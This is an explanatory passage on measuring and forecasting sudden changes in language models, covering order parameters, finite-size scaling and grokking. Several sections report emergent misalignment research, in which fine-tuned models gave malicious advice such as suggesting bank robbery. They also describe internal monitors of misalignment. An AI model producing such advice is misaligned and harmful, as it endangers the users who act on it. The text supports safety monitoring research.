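Repeated pre-training runs are rare even in research on small models. *SPICE* (2026), whose models have at most a few hundred million parameters, used one seed per configuration because of the cost, and lists several recent studies that did the same. Frontier developers normally train one full-size model of each design, so they have to estimate the chance of success at that size from smaller models.

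### What a forecast should state

When outcomes are bimodal, a single predicted score can describe a result that almost never happens. At the middle size in the worked example, the average score is 40%, but every run scores either zero or 80%. A useful forecast gives the probability that the run will succeed and the likely range of scores if it does. If a planned model has a 50% chance of learning a dangerous skill, and 90% of successful models would pass the alert threshold, its chance of passing the threshold is 45%. A developer may well want to prepare stronger safeguards for that risk, even though the expected score is below the threshold.

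Estimating the probability of success takes many runs. A single failed run is compatible with a success rate of 95%. If three of ten small models succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is roughly 7% to 65%. With 60 successes in 200 runs, it narrows to about 24% to 37%. Lourie and colleagues report that developers spend more on experiments than on the final training run, so some could afford to repeat their small runs more often. They would also need to tune those models well, or the estimated success rate could be too low.

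Repeated runs are most useful once some models have begun to succeed, because a forecaster can then track the success rate as models grow. If every small run fails, the models may be below the minimum capacity, and the results will not show what that minimum is. The success rate is also an average over seeds, so it gives only a probability that a particular run will succeed. Developers may be able to forecast that run more precisely once it is under way by watching for changes inside the model.

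The chance that at least one model gains a dangerous ability also depends on how many developers try and how often. If five developers each independently train a model with a 30% chance of gaining the ability, there is an 83% chance that at least one model will gain it. Someone with an open-weight model can fine-tune it repeatedly and keep the best result, and 20 independent attempts with a 10% chance each give an 88% chance of at least one success. In their plain-language summary for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Zhao and colleagues warn against trusting a single model to show what a given size can do. For a government worried about what anyone could build, the smallest size at which a model can gain the ability may matter more than the size at which most models do.

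## Order parameters: choosing what to measure

Some abrupt changes are real. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, for example, the addition models formed two separate clusters even under a continuous loss. To study such a change, a researcher needs what physicists call an order parameter, a quantity that shows which state the model is in. It should preferably not be the score whose jump needs explaining.

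### From a magnet to a model

Each atom in a piece of iron acts like a tiny magnet. In a simplified model where every atom points either up or down, the magnetization is

m = |number up − number down| / total number.

In iron, the order parameter m is the fraction of atoms pointing up minus the fraction pointing down, so m is 0.8 if 90% point up and zero if they split evenly. The experimenter varies the temperature, which is called the control parameter. Above about 770°C, heat scrambles the atoms' directions and m stays near zero. As the iron cools below that temperature, the atoms tend to line up and m rises. Measuring m is therefore enough to tell which state the iron is in, without tracking each atom.

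An order parameter can change abruptly or continuously at a phase transition. The density of water drops abruptly when it boils, but the magnetization of cooling iron grows continuously from zero.

The control parameter for a language model might be its size, the training step, the share of harmful examples in its data, or a number in the prompt. Most of these are messier than temperature. Krakauer and colleagues point out that "scale" is plotted as a single quantity but stands for huge numbers of interdependent parameters, a large body of text, or both. A physicist can hold iron at one temperature until it settles, but a model at a given training step is still changing, and its state depends on the order of the data it was trained on.

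A useful order parameter must take clearly different values in the two states. The researcher must define it before seeing the result, because among thousands of possible measurements a few will change at any given moment. It must also track the behaviour or mechanism of interest, not something that happens to change at the same time, such as answer length.

Test accuracy is a poor order parameter when the aim is to explain a jump in accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that if nothing else changes, the transition may be an artifact of the benchmark. The case for a real transition is stronger if an internal measure, such as one based on the frequencies a grokking network uses, changes before accuracy does. Accuracy can also miss a transition, because a model that switches from memorised sums to a general method of addition may score the same on familiar sums before and after.

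Choosing an order parameter is easiest when researchers know the mechanism. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies how a small attention network learns to copy by looking back at the previous token. It describes the network's attention as a mixture of two patterns, one that spreads attention evenly over the text and one that picks out the previous token. The strengths of these patterns serve as order parameters and show whether the network ignores the context, averages over it or copies from it. Researchers lack such a detailed account of most dangerous abilities, so they have tried more general measurements.

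### Distances between outputs

One approach is to look for any large change in what a model writes, without deciding beforehand what kind of change matters. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, borrowed this method from physics. They compared the probabilities of a model's possible outputs at neighbouring settings of a control parameter. One of their measures is the total variation distance,

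D(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of text x at the two settings. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two settings never produce the same text.

They asked models whether a number T is larger than 42. Suppose a model answers "True" with probability 0.05 at T = 41, 0.10 at 42, 0.90 at 43 and 0.95 at 44, and otherwise answers "False". The distances between neighbours are then 0.05, 0.80 and 0.05, with a peak between 42 and 43. A version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions and a chat version of Llama 3 8B both showed a peak like this around 42. The models without such training showed none.

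The method detects changes without explaining them. When Arnold and colleagues gave models only a number as the prompt, every Pythia model showed a peak between 2020 and 2021. The likely reason is that Pythia's tokenizer encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 upwards as two. The outputs did change abruptly, but the models hadn't gained an ability.

A peak may also come from a single odd measurement. Suppose the probability of some answer at five successive checkpoints (saved versions of a model) is 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints gives two peaks of 0.8, though the model ends up where it started. Comparing averages of two checkpoints on each side halves the peaks to 0.4, whereas a lasting change from 0.1 to 0.9 would still give 0.8. Arnold and colleagues tested Pythia on very short prompts throughout training and found temporary changes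 like this at around 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 steps.

The spacing of the measurements matters too. For the version of the distance that the researchers used most, halving the gap between settings cuts the distance to about a quarter if the change is smooth, but would leave it the same across a true break. A forecaster who sees a peak between two widely spaced checkpoints should therefore test the checkpoints between them before calling it a jump.

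### Traits scored by a model judge

A more targeted approach is to describe a trait in plain language and have another model score answers for it. Researchers have used this mostly to study emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) reported the effect after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank.

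Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025) combined judges with the distance method to measure how much a model's outputs changed overall during fine-tuning, and how much of that change showed up in each trait, such as alignment or wordiness.

In an invented example, suppose the distance between a model's answers before and after fine-tuning is 0.80. If the share of misaligned answers rises from 0 to 4%, the distance between the judge's alignment labels is 0.04, so alignment captures 5% of the change. If the share of short answers rises from 10% to 70%, length captures 75%. The percentages don't have to add up to 100, because traits can overlap.

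*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports Arnold and Lörch's finding that alignment made up only about 3% of the total change and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. An overall distance measure therefore mostly tracks changes a safety team doesn't care about, and may peak before alignment deteriorates. The small change in alignment can still be dangerous, since a few malicious answers can matter more than a complete change of style.

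Arnold and Lörch also found that behaviour changed later than the peak in the gradient norm would suggest. The gradient norm measures how strongly the current training examples push on the model's parameters. A lag is plausible because behaviour depends on all the parameter changes so far, while the gradient norm describes only the current push. The peak is therefore a poor guide to when behaviour changed.

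Applying a threshold to judges' scores can also make a gradual change look sudden. Judges often score alignment from 0 to 100, and researchers count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. Suppose scores at each checkpoint are spread evenly over a 20-point range, and the average falls from 60 to 50, 40, 30 and 20. The share of misaligned answers is then 0%, 0%, 0%, 50% and 100%. The share appears to jump, much as exact-match scores do, even though the average falls steadily. Reporting the average score as well would show the steady decline.

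The choice of questions also affects the measured rate. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 20% on their eight best-known questions, which they picked after seeing which ones drew interesting answers. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Questions picked for striking answers are useful for demonstrating an effect, but they exaggerate its size.

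Whether researchers detect a change can also depend on which trait they measure. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Alignment fell significantly in 7 runs and truthfulness in 13, but both fell in only 5. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds.

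In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment barely changed for the first 8 of 40 training steps and then fell sharply. By then, the model had learned 93% of the coding task. Across all seven cases, the models had also learned an average of 93% of the task at the last safe checkpoint. The researchers counted a checkpoint as safe if it showed no statistically significant loss of alignment. A larger test would detect smaller losses, so it might put the onset earlier. The late onset also depended on the training data. When the models learned from reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task.

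Changing the control parameter can make the same behaviour look more gradual. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misalignment with the loss on the fine-tuning data and found that, in most cases, misalignment rose gradually, roughly logarithmically, as the loss fell. If the loss drops quickly early in training, the same relationship will look abrupt on a graph against training steps. The speed still matters to a developer deciding when to stop a run, but it may come from how fast the model learned its training data rather than from a separate switch to a misaligned state.

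### Directions inside the model

Other researchers look for the change inside the model. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) built simple examples of emergent misalignment using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The simplest adapter is defined by two vectors (lists of numbers), so researchers can track each vector's direction throughout training.

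To detect a turn at step t, one can compare a vector v with its values five steps earlier and later:

turn(t) = cos(v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t)).

The result is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and +1 if it reverses. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp turn and a peak in the gradient norm near the point where misalignment appeared.

Strictly speaking, neither of these is an order parameter. Both can spike during a change and then fall back, so they may show when something changed but not which state the model is in afterwards. A better candidate is the model's position along a direction associated with misalignment,

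m = h · d,

where h is the model's average internal activity on a set of prompts and d is the direction. If misalignment is a distinct state, m should stay low before the change and high after it.

There is good evidence that some such directions influence behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning and found a feature they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. When the researchers varied the share of incorrect training examples, the feature was already active at 5%, a share at which their tests did not yet show misalignment. But they had picked it from 2.1 million features partly because it became more active in models already known to be misaligned. A fair test of the feature as an order parameter would use models that played no part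 in selecting it.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components responsible. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on different kinds of bad advice, and found the attention heads that pushed each copy furthest towards its misaligned direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the original model:

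| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to misalignment, though the test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Haseeb and Tahir warn that the direction may also reflect the content or style of the answers. They traced the heads in finished models, so the results don't show whether the change during training was sudden.

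Researchers can choose directions in advance. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) defined seven before fine-tuning began, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they gave the model opposing instructions, such as to be safe or to ignore all safety limits, and took the difference between its average internal activity under the two. They then tracked how far four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters moved along all seven directions. On training data not used to set it up, the method missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

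A single number was not enough to measure misalignment. One combination of the seven traits explained 78.6% of the variation in how the models moved, yet two Llama runs that had moved equally far along it gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time. Telling them apart required all seven measurements. This counts against the idea that misalignment has one order parameter like magnetization. The distance moved also depended on the training method. When training changed all the parameters and not just an adapter, the distance levelled off within 10 steps and no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

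Other plausible internal measures have failed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculated the direction of parameter change that would initially make a model favour misaligned answers fastest. The parameter changes in three models that became misaligned matched this direction less closely than a single training step on harmless chat did. A measure can therefore be mathematically tied to misalignment at the start of training and still not distinguish harmful training from harmless training.

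### The dispute over a transition

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether Turner and colleagues' signs of a transition hold up. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs trained on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and others followed the opposite order. In physics, such a loop can reveal whether a system's state depends on its history as well as the control parameter's current value. The researchers used both the simplest adapter and a larger one. At intervals during training, a model judged 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

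Training on risky answers made the model broadly misaligned. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and it then stayed aligned even when trained on risky answers again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

The paper is not entirely clear about what changed when length was controlled. Its abstract says that the rapid realignment largely disappeared, while the results section mainly describes the loss of the lasting resistance. Either way, the earlier runs had not shown that a few safe examples can permanently fix a model. Length may matter because longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 long examples provide more training than 40 short ones. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment in their model. The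 new result is a reason to check answer lengths in that experiment too, but it doesn't show that length explains the recovery.

Rao and colleagues also found no reliable internal signs of a transition. The gradient norm had no clear peak except one around step 200, which they considered spurious. The simplest adapter's direction also changed sharply at step 200 during its first training on risky answers, but they saw no link to misalignment. Later phases had no comparable spike, and the adapter's direction kept swinging back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

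This is weaker evidence against Turner and colleagues than it appears. According to the paper's labels, the turn comes from the simplest adapter, but the misalignment scores it is compared with come from the larger one. The third phase is also hard to interpret, because if those runs used the original answers of unequal length, the model stayed aligned in that phase and the absence of a spike would be unsurprising. The experiments also used only one model and mostly one subject.

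Turner and colleagues can still claim that a sharp internal turn accompanied misalignment in their own very simple setting, but not that it is a general marker of misalignment. Developers should test it on their own models before relying on it. Rao and colleagues can claim that some striking results about recovery depended on answer length, and that the reported signs did not reliably predict onset in their runs. They acknowledge that they have not shown emergent misalignment to be an illusion. Their correction for length concerns recovery, so it leaves open how suddenly models become misaligned.

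### Several measurements of the same text

Several measurements that change together might seem more convincing than one, which can mislead. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, make this argument about a model with 3.6 million parameters, trained character by character on Shakespeare. They generated text throughout training and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Around steps 230 to 250, several statistics changed at once in all five training runs, while the training loss stayed smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply.

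Their main order parameter was the dispersion, the variance of a count divided by its mean. They split the text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. If words of one kind occur rarely and independently, the dispersion is close to 1. A lower value means the counts are more regular. During training, the dispersion of correct words fell from near 1 to well below it, while that of incorrect words rose towards 1. Hong and Hong interpret these changes as a reorganisation of the model.

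But simple arithmetic produces the same exchange. Every window has 21 words, so each additional correct word means one fewer incorrect word. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the dispersion is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones:

| Chance that a word is correct | Dispersion of correct words | Dispersion of incorrect words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
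| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The exchange therefore happens whenever a model goes from mostly wrong words to mostly right ones, however gradually it improves. Another of the paper's statistics, which measures how far the counts are from the pattern expected of rare, independent events, also follows the share of correct words. So the two statistics can't count as independent confirmation of a transition. The arithmetic leaves some details unexplained, such as a brief return of the correct words' dispersion towards 1 during the change.

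Word length and the variety of errors measure different things, but both are calculated from the same text. According to the paper, the model usually generated that text by choosing the most probable character at each step. A small change in probabilities can then switch the output from one character to another and alter every statistic at once. Repeating the analysis on randomly sampled text, or on the probabilities themselves, would show whether the jump still appears. The agreement between five runs suggests that something repeatable happened at this point in training, but not that it was a phase transition.

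### A simpler description of the model

Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "emergence" for internal reorganisation, so they would not accept any of these output statistics as proof of it. They would also require researchers to find a few internal variables that explain and predict the behaviour without reference to individual parameters, as magnetization does for iron.

They consider the requirement especially important for systems that learn from rich data. Large-scale order among iron atoms needs an explanation because the atoms are simple and nearly identical. A language model learns from an enormous amount of structured text, and training adjusts each of its parameters separately. A new ability may therefore reflect many separate pieces of learning, with no simpler organisation behind them.

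The case of OthelloGPT, a model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, shows how hard the standard is to meet. Researchers found what looked like a compact internal representation of the board, which would be a good example of a simpler description. But a later study argued that it was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the model used the representation to choose its moves.

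By this standard, the work on misalignment directions is promising but incomplete. A few internal quantities predict how a model will answer many unrelated questions, and changing them changes its behaviour. But replacing five heads still left 22.9% of the medical model's answers misaligned, and Nghiem and colleagues needed seven measurements to separate cases that looked the same on a single measurement.

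The standard is also stricter than early warning requires. Krakauer and colleagues describe a program that works only once its last part is in place. Its performance jumps, but they would not call this emergence, because no simpler organisation has appeared. A dangerous ability could arrive in the same way, and a safety team would need to know about the jump whether or not it counts as emergence.

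## Finite-size scaling: testing whether a change sharpens with size

An order parameter can show which state a model is in, but even a steep change in it does not establish a phase transition. To establish one, physicists compare systems of several sizes, a method called finite-size scaling. Researchers have begun applying it to small neural networks, mostly on toy problems. Their results don't transfer directly to frontier models, but the method's central quantity, the width of a change, can help a developer decide how often to test.

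### Why one steep curve cannot settle the question

Strictly, a phase transition is a singularity, a point where some quantity jumps or its slope becomes infinite. No finite system has one. The magnetization of a small piece of iron, for example, is a weighted average over a finite number of arrangements of its atoms, and each weight varies smoothly with temperature, so the average does too. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, compare a phase transition to a sum of continuous functions that approaches a discontinuous one as more terms are added. In a finite system, the jump is therefore rounded into a smooth change. A kettle holds so many water molecules that nobody could measure this rounding, but it may be obvious in a small neural network.

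Voting shows the difference between a phase transition and a smooth crossover. Suppose each person independently votes yes with probability x. With about 100 voters, the chance that yes wins rises from 10% to 90% as x goes from 43.6% to 56.4%. With 10,000 voters, the same rise happens between 49.4% and 50.6%. The curve is smooth for any number of voters, but it approaches a vertical step at 50% as the number grows.

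Now suppose each voter's chance of saying yes rises from 10% to 90% as a campaign's budget goes from $4 million to $5 million. The expected share of yes votes follows that steep curve whether there are 100 voters or 100 million. This is a smooth crossover, because a larger electorate does not make the curve sharper. Someone who saw the curve for only one size of electorate could not tell which kind of change it was.

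### The scaling form

Near a continuous phase transition, the order parameter m of a system of size N should follow

m ≈ N^(−β/ν) F((x − x_c) N^(1/ν)).

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the control parameter, and x_c is its critical value, where the transition would occur in an infinitely large system.
- β describes how m grows just past the critical value in a very large system, where m is proportional to |x − x_c|^β.
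- ν describes how the correlation length grows near x_c. This is the distance over which parts of the system influence each other, and it is proportional to |x − x_c|^(−ν).
- F is a single curve that applies to every size.

Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, explain the transition's width by comparing the correlation length with the system's size, N. A system behaves as if it were infinite while its correlation length is much smaller than N, and the rounding starts when the two are about equal. Setting the correlation length, which scales as |x − x_c|^(−ν), equal to N gives a width of |x − x_c| = N^(−1/ν), up to a constant. If ν is 2, a system 100 times larger has a transition 10 times narrower, because 100^(1/2) = 10. The majority vote follows this rule, with N as the number of voters.

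| ν | Narrowing when size doubles | Narrowing when size grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 10 times |
| 8 | 1.09 times | 1.8 times |

A transition with a large ν is hard to distinguish from a crossover because it barely narrows over any testable range of sizes. Small systems also deviate from the formula, so a poor fit at small sizes does not rule out a transition. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes a correction for this deviation that shrinks as N^(−ω), where ω is another exponent.

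In physics, N is usually the length of the system. A neural network has no obvious length, so researchers first have to decide what counts as its size.

### The tests and how each can fail

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the standard tests in sequence, so that the claim of a phase transition can fail at any step.

The easiest test is to check whether the curve of m against x gets steeper as the system grows. If the change in m is equally wide at every size, it is a crossover. Narrowing alone is weak evidence of a discontinuity, since a crossover can narrow for a while and then stop.

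Next, the researcher looks for a common crossing point, using a quantity called the Binder cumulant:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²).

The angle brackets mean an average over repeated measurements, which for neural networks means repeated training runs. U is 2/3 if every run gives the same nonzero value of m, and 0 if the values form a bell curve centred on zero. The factor N^(−β/ν) cancels in U because it appears to the fourth power in both the numerator and the denominator. U then depends only on (x − x_c)N^(1/ν), which is zero at x_c for every size, so plots of U against x for different sizes should all cross at x_c. The claim fails if the curves don't cross, or if the crossing keeps drifting as the systems get larger.

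The third test measures fluctuations using the susceptibility, which is the variance of m multiplied by the size of the system, up to a constant. As the system gets larger, the peak of the susceptibility levels off at a crossover but keeps growing at a phase transition, in proportion to N^(γ/ν), where γ is another exponent.

The most demanding test, which physicists call data collapse, is to plot m·N^(β/ν) against (x − x_c)N^(1/ν) and see whether the curves for all sizes coincide. The test fails if no choice of exponents brings the curves together. It is uninformative if very different exponents work equally well, because then we cannot tell from the data how fast the transition narrows.

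Asking whether the transition is continuous, as in cooling iron, or abrupt, as in boiling water, makes sense only after these tests. In an abrupt transition, which physicists call first-order, the two states remain distinct and can coexist. Repeated runs near x_c may therefore form two clusters, and U can fall below zero. For example, if m is 1 in a tenth of runs and 0 in the rest, U is 1 − 0.1/(3 × 0.01), or about −2.3. The distinction matters for early warning because fluctuations grow as a system approaches a continuous transition but may not grow before a first-order one.

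### Grokking in clock arithmetic

Most attempts to run these tests on neural networks use grokking, in which a network starts to solve new examples long after it has memorised its training set. The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock with p hours. If p is 53, then 40 + 20 gives 7, because 60 is 7 more than 53. The researcher trains a network on a fraction f of the p² possible pairs of numbers and tests it on the rest. Earlier work found that a network that groks replaces its memorised answers with a general method based on periodic waves, in which adding two numbers resembles adding two angles. The task suits finite-size scaling because training takes little enough compute to repeat thousands of times.

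Bi and colleagues use p, the number of different numbers on the clock, as the size of the system. Mathematicians call this the order of the group. They rejected the network's parameter count, width and depth as measures of size because changing any of these produces a different kind of model. Changing p changes the size of the problem but not the network's basic design. Bi and colleagues considered only prime values of p, so that every clock has the same mathematical structure. The control parameter is f, the share of pairs used for training.

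Their order parameter describes the network's internal activity. They run unseen pairs through a trained network, which represents each pair as a list of 128 numbers, and find the independent directions in which these lists vary most. They then calculate

m = log(variation in the top five directions / variation in all the others).

The value of m is 0 when five directions account for half the variation, 2.2 when they account for 90%, and 4.6 when they account for 99%. A high value means the network's activity is concentrated in a few patterns, as one would expect after it learns a general method. The measure does not depend on accuracy, so a quirk in how answers are scored cannot produce the change.

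The main experiment covered 13 primes from 53 to 251, ten training fractions from 15% to 80%, and 50 random seeds for each combination, or 6,500 runs in all. A follow-up used six primes up to 397 and 11 closely spaced fractions near the suspected transition.

| | Main grid | Follow-up grid |
|---|---|---|
| Range of p | 53 to 251 | 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions | 15% to 80% | 36% to 46% |
| Where the Binder curves cross | f = 0.390 | f = 0.418 |
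| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference against a crossover | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The curves became steeper as p grew, and the crossings did not drift significantly within either grid. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) scores how well a formula fits the data, with a penalty for each adjustable number. In both grids, a formula in which the susceptibility peak keeps growing scored better than one in which it levels off. On the main grid, the AIC differences were similar for subtraction (9.2) and multiplication (8.7). Differences above about 10 count as strong evidence.

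Bi and colleagues could not determine the order of the transition. Results from the main grid suggested a continuous transition. In the follow-up, U fell below zero for the two largest primes, which suggests a first-order transition, but the 50 runs at each setting showed no sign of two clusters.

### How well the result holds up

The crossing moved by 0.028 between the grids, more than the whole spread of crossings in the follow-up. The main experiment's coarse grid may explain this, because it included no fractions between 0.40 and 0.50 and the researchers had to interpolate. The estimate also depends on which crossings are kept. Bi and colleagues kept only those on what they call the dominant branch, and their appendix reports 0.411 for the same addition runs under an earlier selection. The crossing could also be drifting upwards with p too slowly to show within one grid. The follow-up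 is not fully independent of the main experiment, since four of its six primes were already in the main grid.

The evidence from fluctuations is more limited than the AIC difference of 16.8 suggests, because that figure comes from only six points on the follow-up grid. Both formulas have two adjustable numbers, so the AIC difference depends only on their squared errors and the number of data points. With one peak per prime, the difference of 11.4 on the main grid means that the crossover formula's squared error was 2.4 times as large as the other formula's. On the follow-up grid, it was 16 times as large.

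Bi and colleagues also tried only one crossover formula, in which the peak is proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), where b is a fitted constant. Under this formula, doubling p can at most double the peak. If the measured peaks grew faster than that, the formula could not fit them well, even if they would have levelled off at larger p. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens, would have been a fairer alternative to test.

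They also calculate susceptibility in an unusual way, multiplying the variance by the number of seeds, which is always 50, instead of by the size of the system. Their susceptibility therefore grows only if the variance grows. Since m has no upper limit, the variance could grow just because larger problems produce larger values of m. Doubling every value would quadruple the variance without any transition.

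The attempt at data collapse failed. Some fits had errors far smaller than the noise in the data should allow, and estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes the researchers compared. For a system 100 times larger, those values imply a transition anywhere from 10 to 1,000,000 times narrower. Bi and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim about the exponents. Their largest p is only 7.5 times their smallest, which is a short range for fitting a power law.

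The negative values of U are also weak evidence for a first-order transition, because a single outlying run can make U negative without a second state. For example, if 49 of 50 runs have m = 1 and one has m = 4, U is −0.2.

Finally, raising p changes more than the size of the problem. At a training fraction of 40%, the number of training pairs rises from about 1,100 at p = 53 to 63,000 at p = 397. Every run had the same limit of 40,000 steps, with up to 512 pairs per step, so a network could train on each pair more than 13,000 times in the smallest problem but only about 320 times in the largest. Some networks on large problems may have needed more steps. Grokking itself may also change with p. In *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026), networks that had just memorised their training pairs got about 38% of new pairs right when p was between 23 and 41, and 76% when p was 97. The delay that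 defines grokking was therefore already shrinking near the bottom of Bi and colleagues' range.

The study is still good evidence that the boundary sharpens over the sizes tested, which no single steep curve could show. It is only modest evidence that the sharpening would continue indefinitely. It also measures how the network's state at the end of training depends on the amount of data it gets. It does not test whether the network changes suddenly during training, which is what most people mean by grokking.

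### Grokking as a change over time

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, took training time as the control parameter and again used p as the size. They trained a simpler, two-layer network on half of all pairs and recorded the epoch (one pass through the training data) at which each run reached 50% accuracy on unseen pairs. They measured width as the spread of these times across runs, divided by their average.

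Over 350 runs and seven values of p, the spread shrank as p^(−1/ν), with ν about 1.4, so doubling p narrowed it by a factor of about 1.6. Data collapse also worked here, with best fits at ν = 1.50 for the accuracy curves and 1.39 for the times. A separate calculation, which repeatedly merged pairs of strongly connected neurons and tracked how their connections changed, gave ν = 1.44.

The agreement is impressive, but Chen and colleagues assumed a continuous transition and did not compare it with a crossover. They also measured width by the spread across runs, which could shrink for another reason. Each run used a different random selection of training pairs, and larger problems have more pairs, so chance differences between selections average out. If that were the only source of variation, the spread would shrink roughly as 1/p, somewhat faster than the measured rate. The smaller spread therefore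 shows that the timing of grokking varied less between runs, but not that grokking became more abrupt within each run.

### The first-order theory

Rubin and colleagues approach grokking from theory and conclude that it is a first-order transition. They study two-layer networks, trained with random noise until they settle, and use as the order parameter Φ how closely each neuron's weights match a useful pattern in the task. The probability of a given value has the form

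log P(Φ) = −d·S(Φ) + constant,

where d is a large number that reflects the size of the problem and S is a smooth function that does not depend on d.

Under this formula, a gradual change can have an abrupt effect. Suppose S has two low points, one for neurons that ignore the pattern and one for neurons that have learned it, and the second is lower by 0.01. A neuron is then 2.7 times as likely to be near the second point as near the first if d is 100, and about 22,000 times as likely if d is 1,000. As the amount of data increases, the heights of the two points change gradually, but in a large system nearly all the probability moves to the second point as soon as it drops below the first.

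In the theory, the neurons also affect each other. When some learn the pattern, the network's remaining error falls, so the others are pushed less strongly to learn it. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour in a shrinking container, where the first droplets relieve the pressure and stop the rest of the vapour from condensing at once. Over a range of conditions, a network therefore contains some neurons that have learned the pattern and some that have not.

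This could explain the puzzle in Bi and colleagues' results. If the two states coexist inside every network, the two clusters would appear among neurons, and a search among training runs could miss them. Nobody has confirmed this for Bi and colleagues' networks, which have a different design. The theory also relies on an approximation that removes the gap between performance on training and test data, so it is a better description of the change in what neurons represent than of the delayed rise in test accuracy.

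### The dimensional account

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) applies finite-size scaling to gradients, which are used to calculate how each parameter should change. A simulation borrowed from earthquake research passes part of each large gradient to neighbouring parameters in an artificial network of connections, which can set off a cascade. The largest cascade grows with the number of parameters N as N^D, and Wang calls the exponent D the effective dimension. In networks learning XOR, a logical function with four possible inputs, D rose from about 0.90 before the jump in accuracy to 1.20 after it. Random gradients gave a value near 1.

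XOR has no separate test examples, so the jump was not grokking in the usual sense. Wang's paper therefore relies on a companion study of modular addition, which it describes as confirming the identical pattern. But in that study, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), D moved in the opposite direction, falling from 1.12 to 0.92. The companion study presents the reversal as a strength because D crosses 1 at the transition in both tasks. A sceptic could reply that a signature is easier to find if it can point in either direction. A value near 1 is also largely built into the method, since every cascade starts from the largest 10% of gradients, and that number grows in proportion to N.

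The bigger problem is that D only describes how cascades grow with the number of parameters at a given stage of training. A change in D at the moment of grokking may be a useful marker, but it does not show that the transition narrows as networks grow, which is what finite-size scaling normally tests.

### Two scaling laws for the same data

Curves for different sizes can cross cleanly without showing how quickly the transition narrows. Pan and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then switched off a random share of their neurons during testing. They used the number of training images, from 10,000 to 60,000, as the measure of size. For networks trained with 10% of neurons switched off, the loss curves crossed when about 60% were switched off during testing. More training data reduced the damaged network's loss below that share and increased it above that share. Accuracy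 fell too gradually to locate the crossing.

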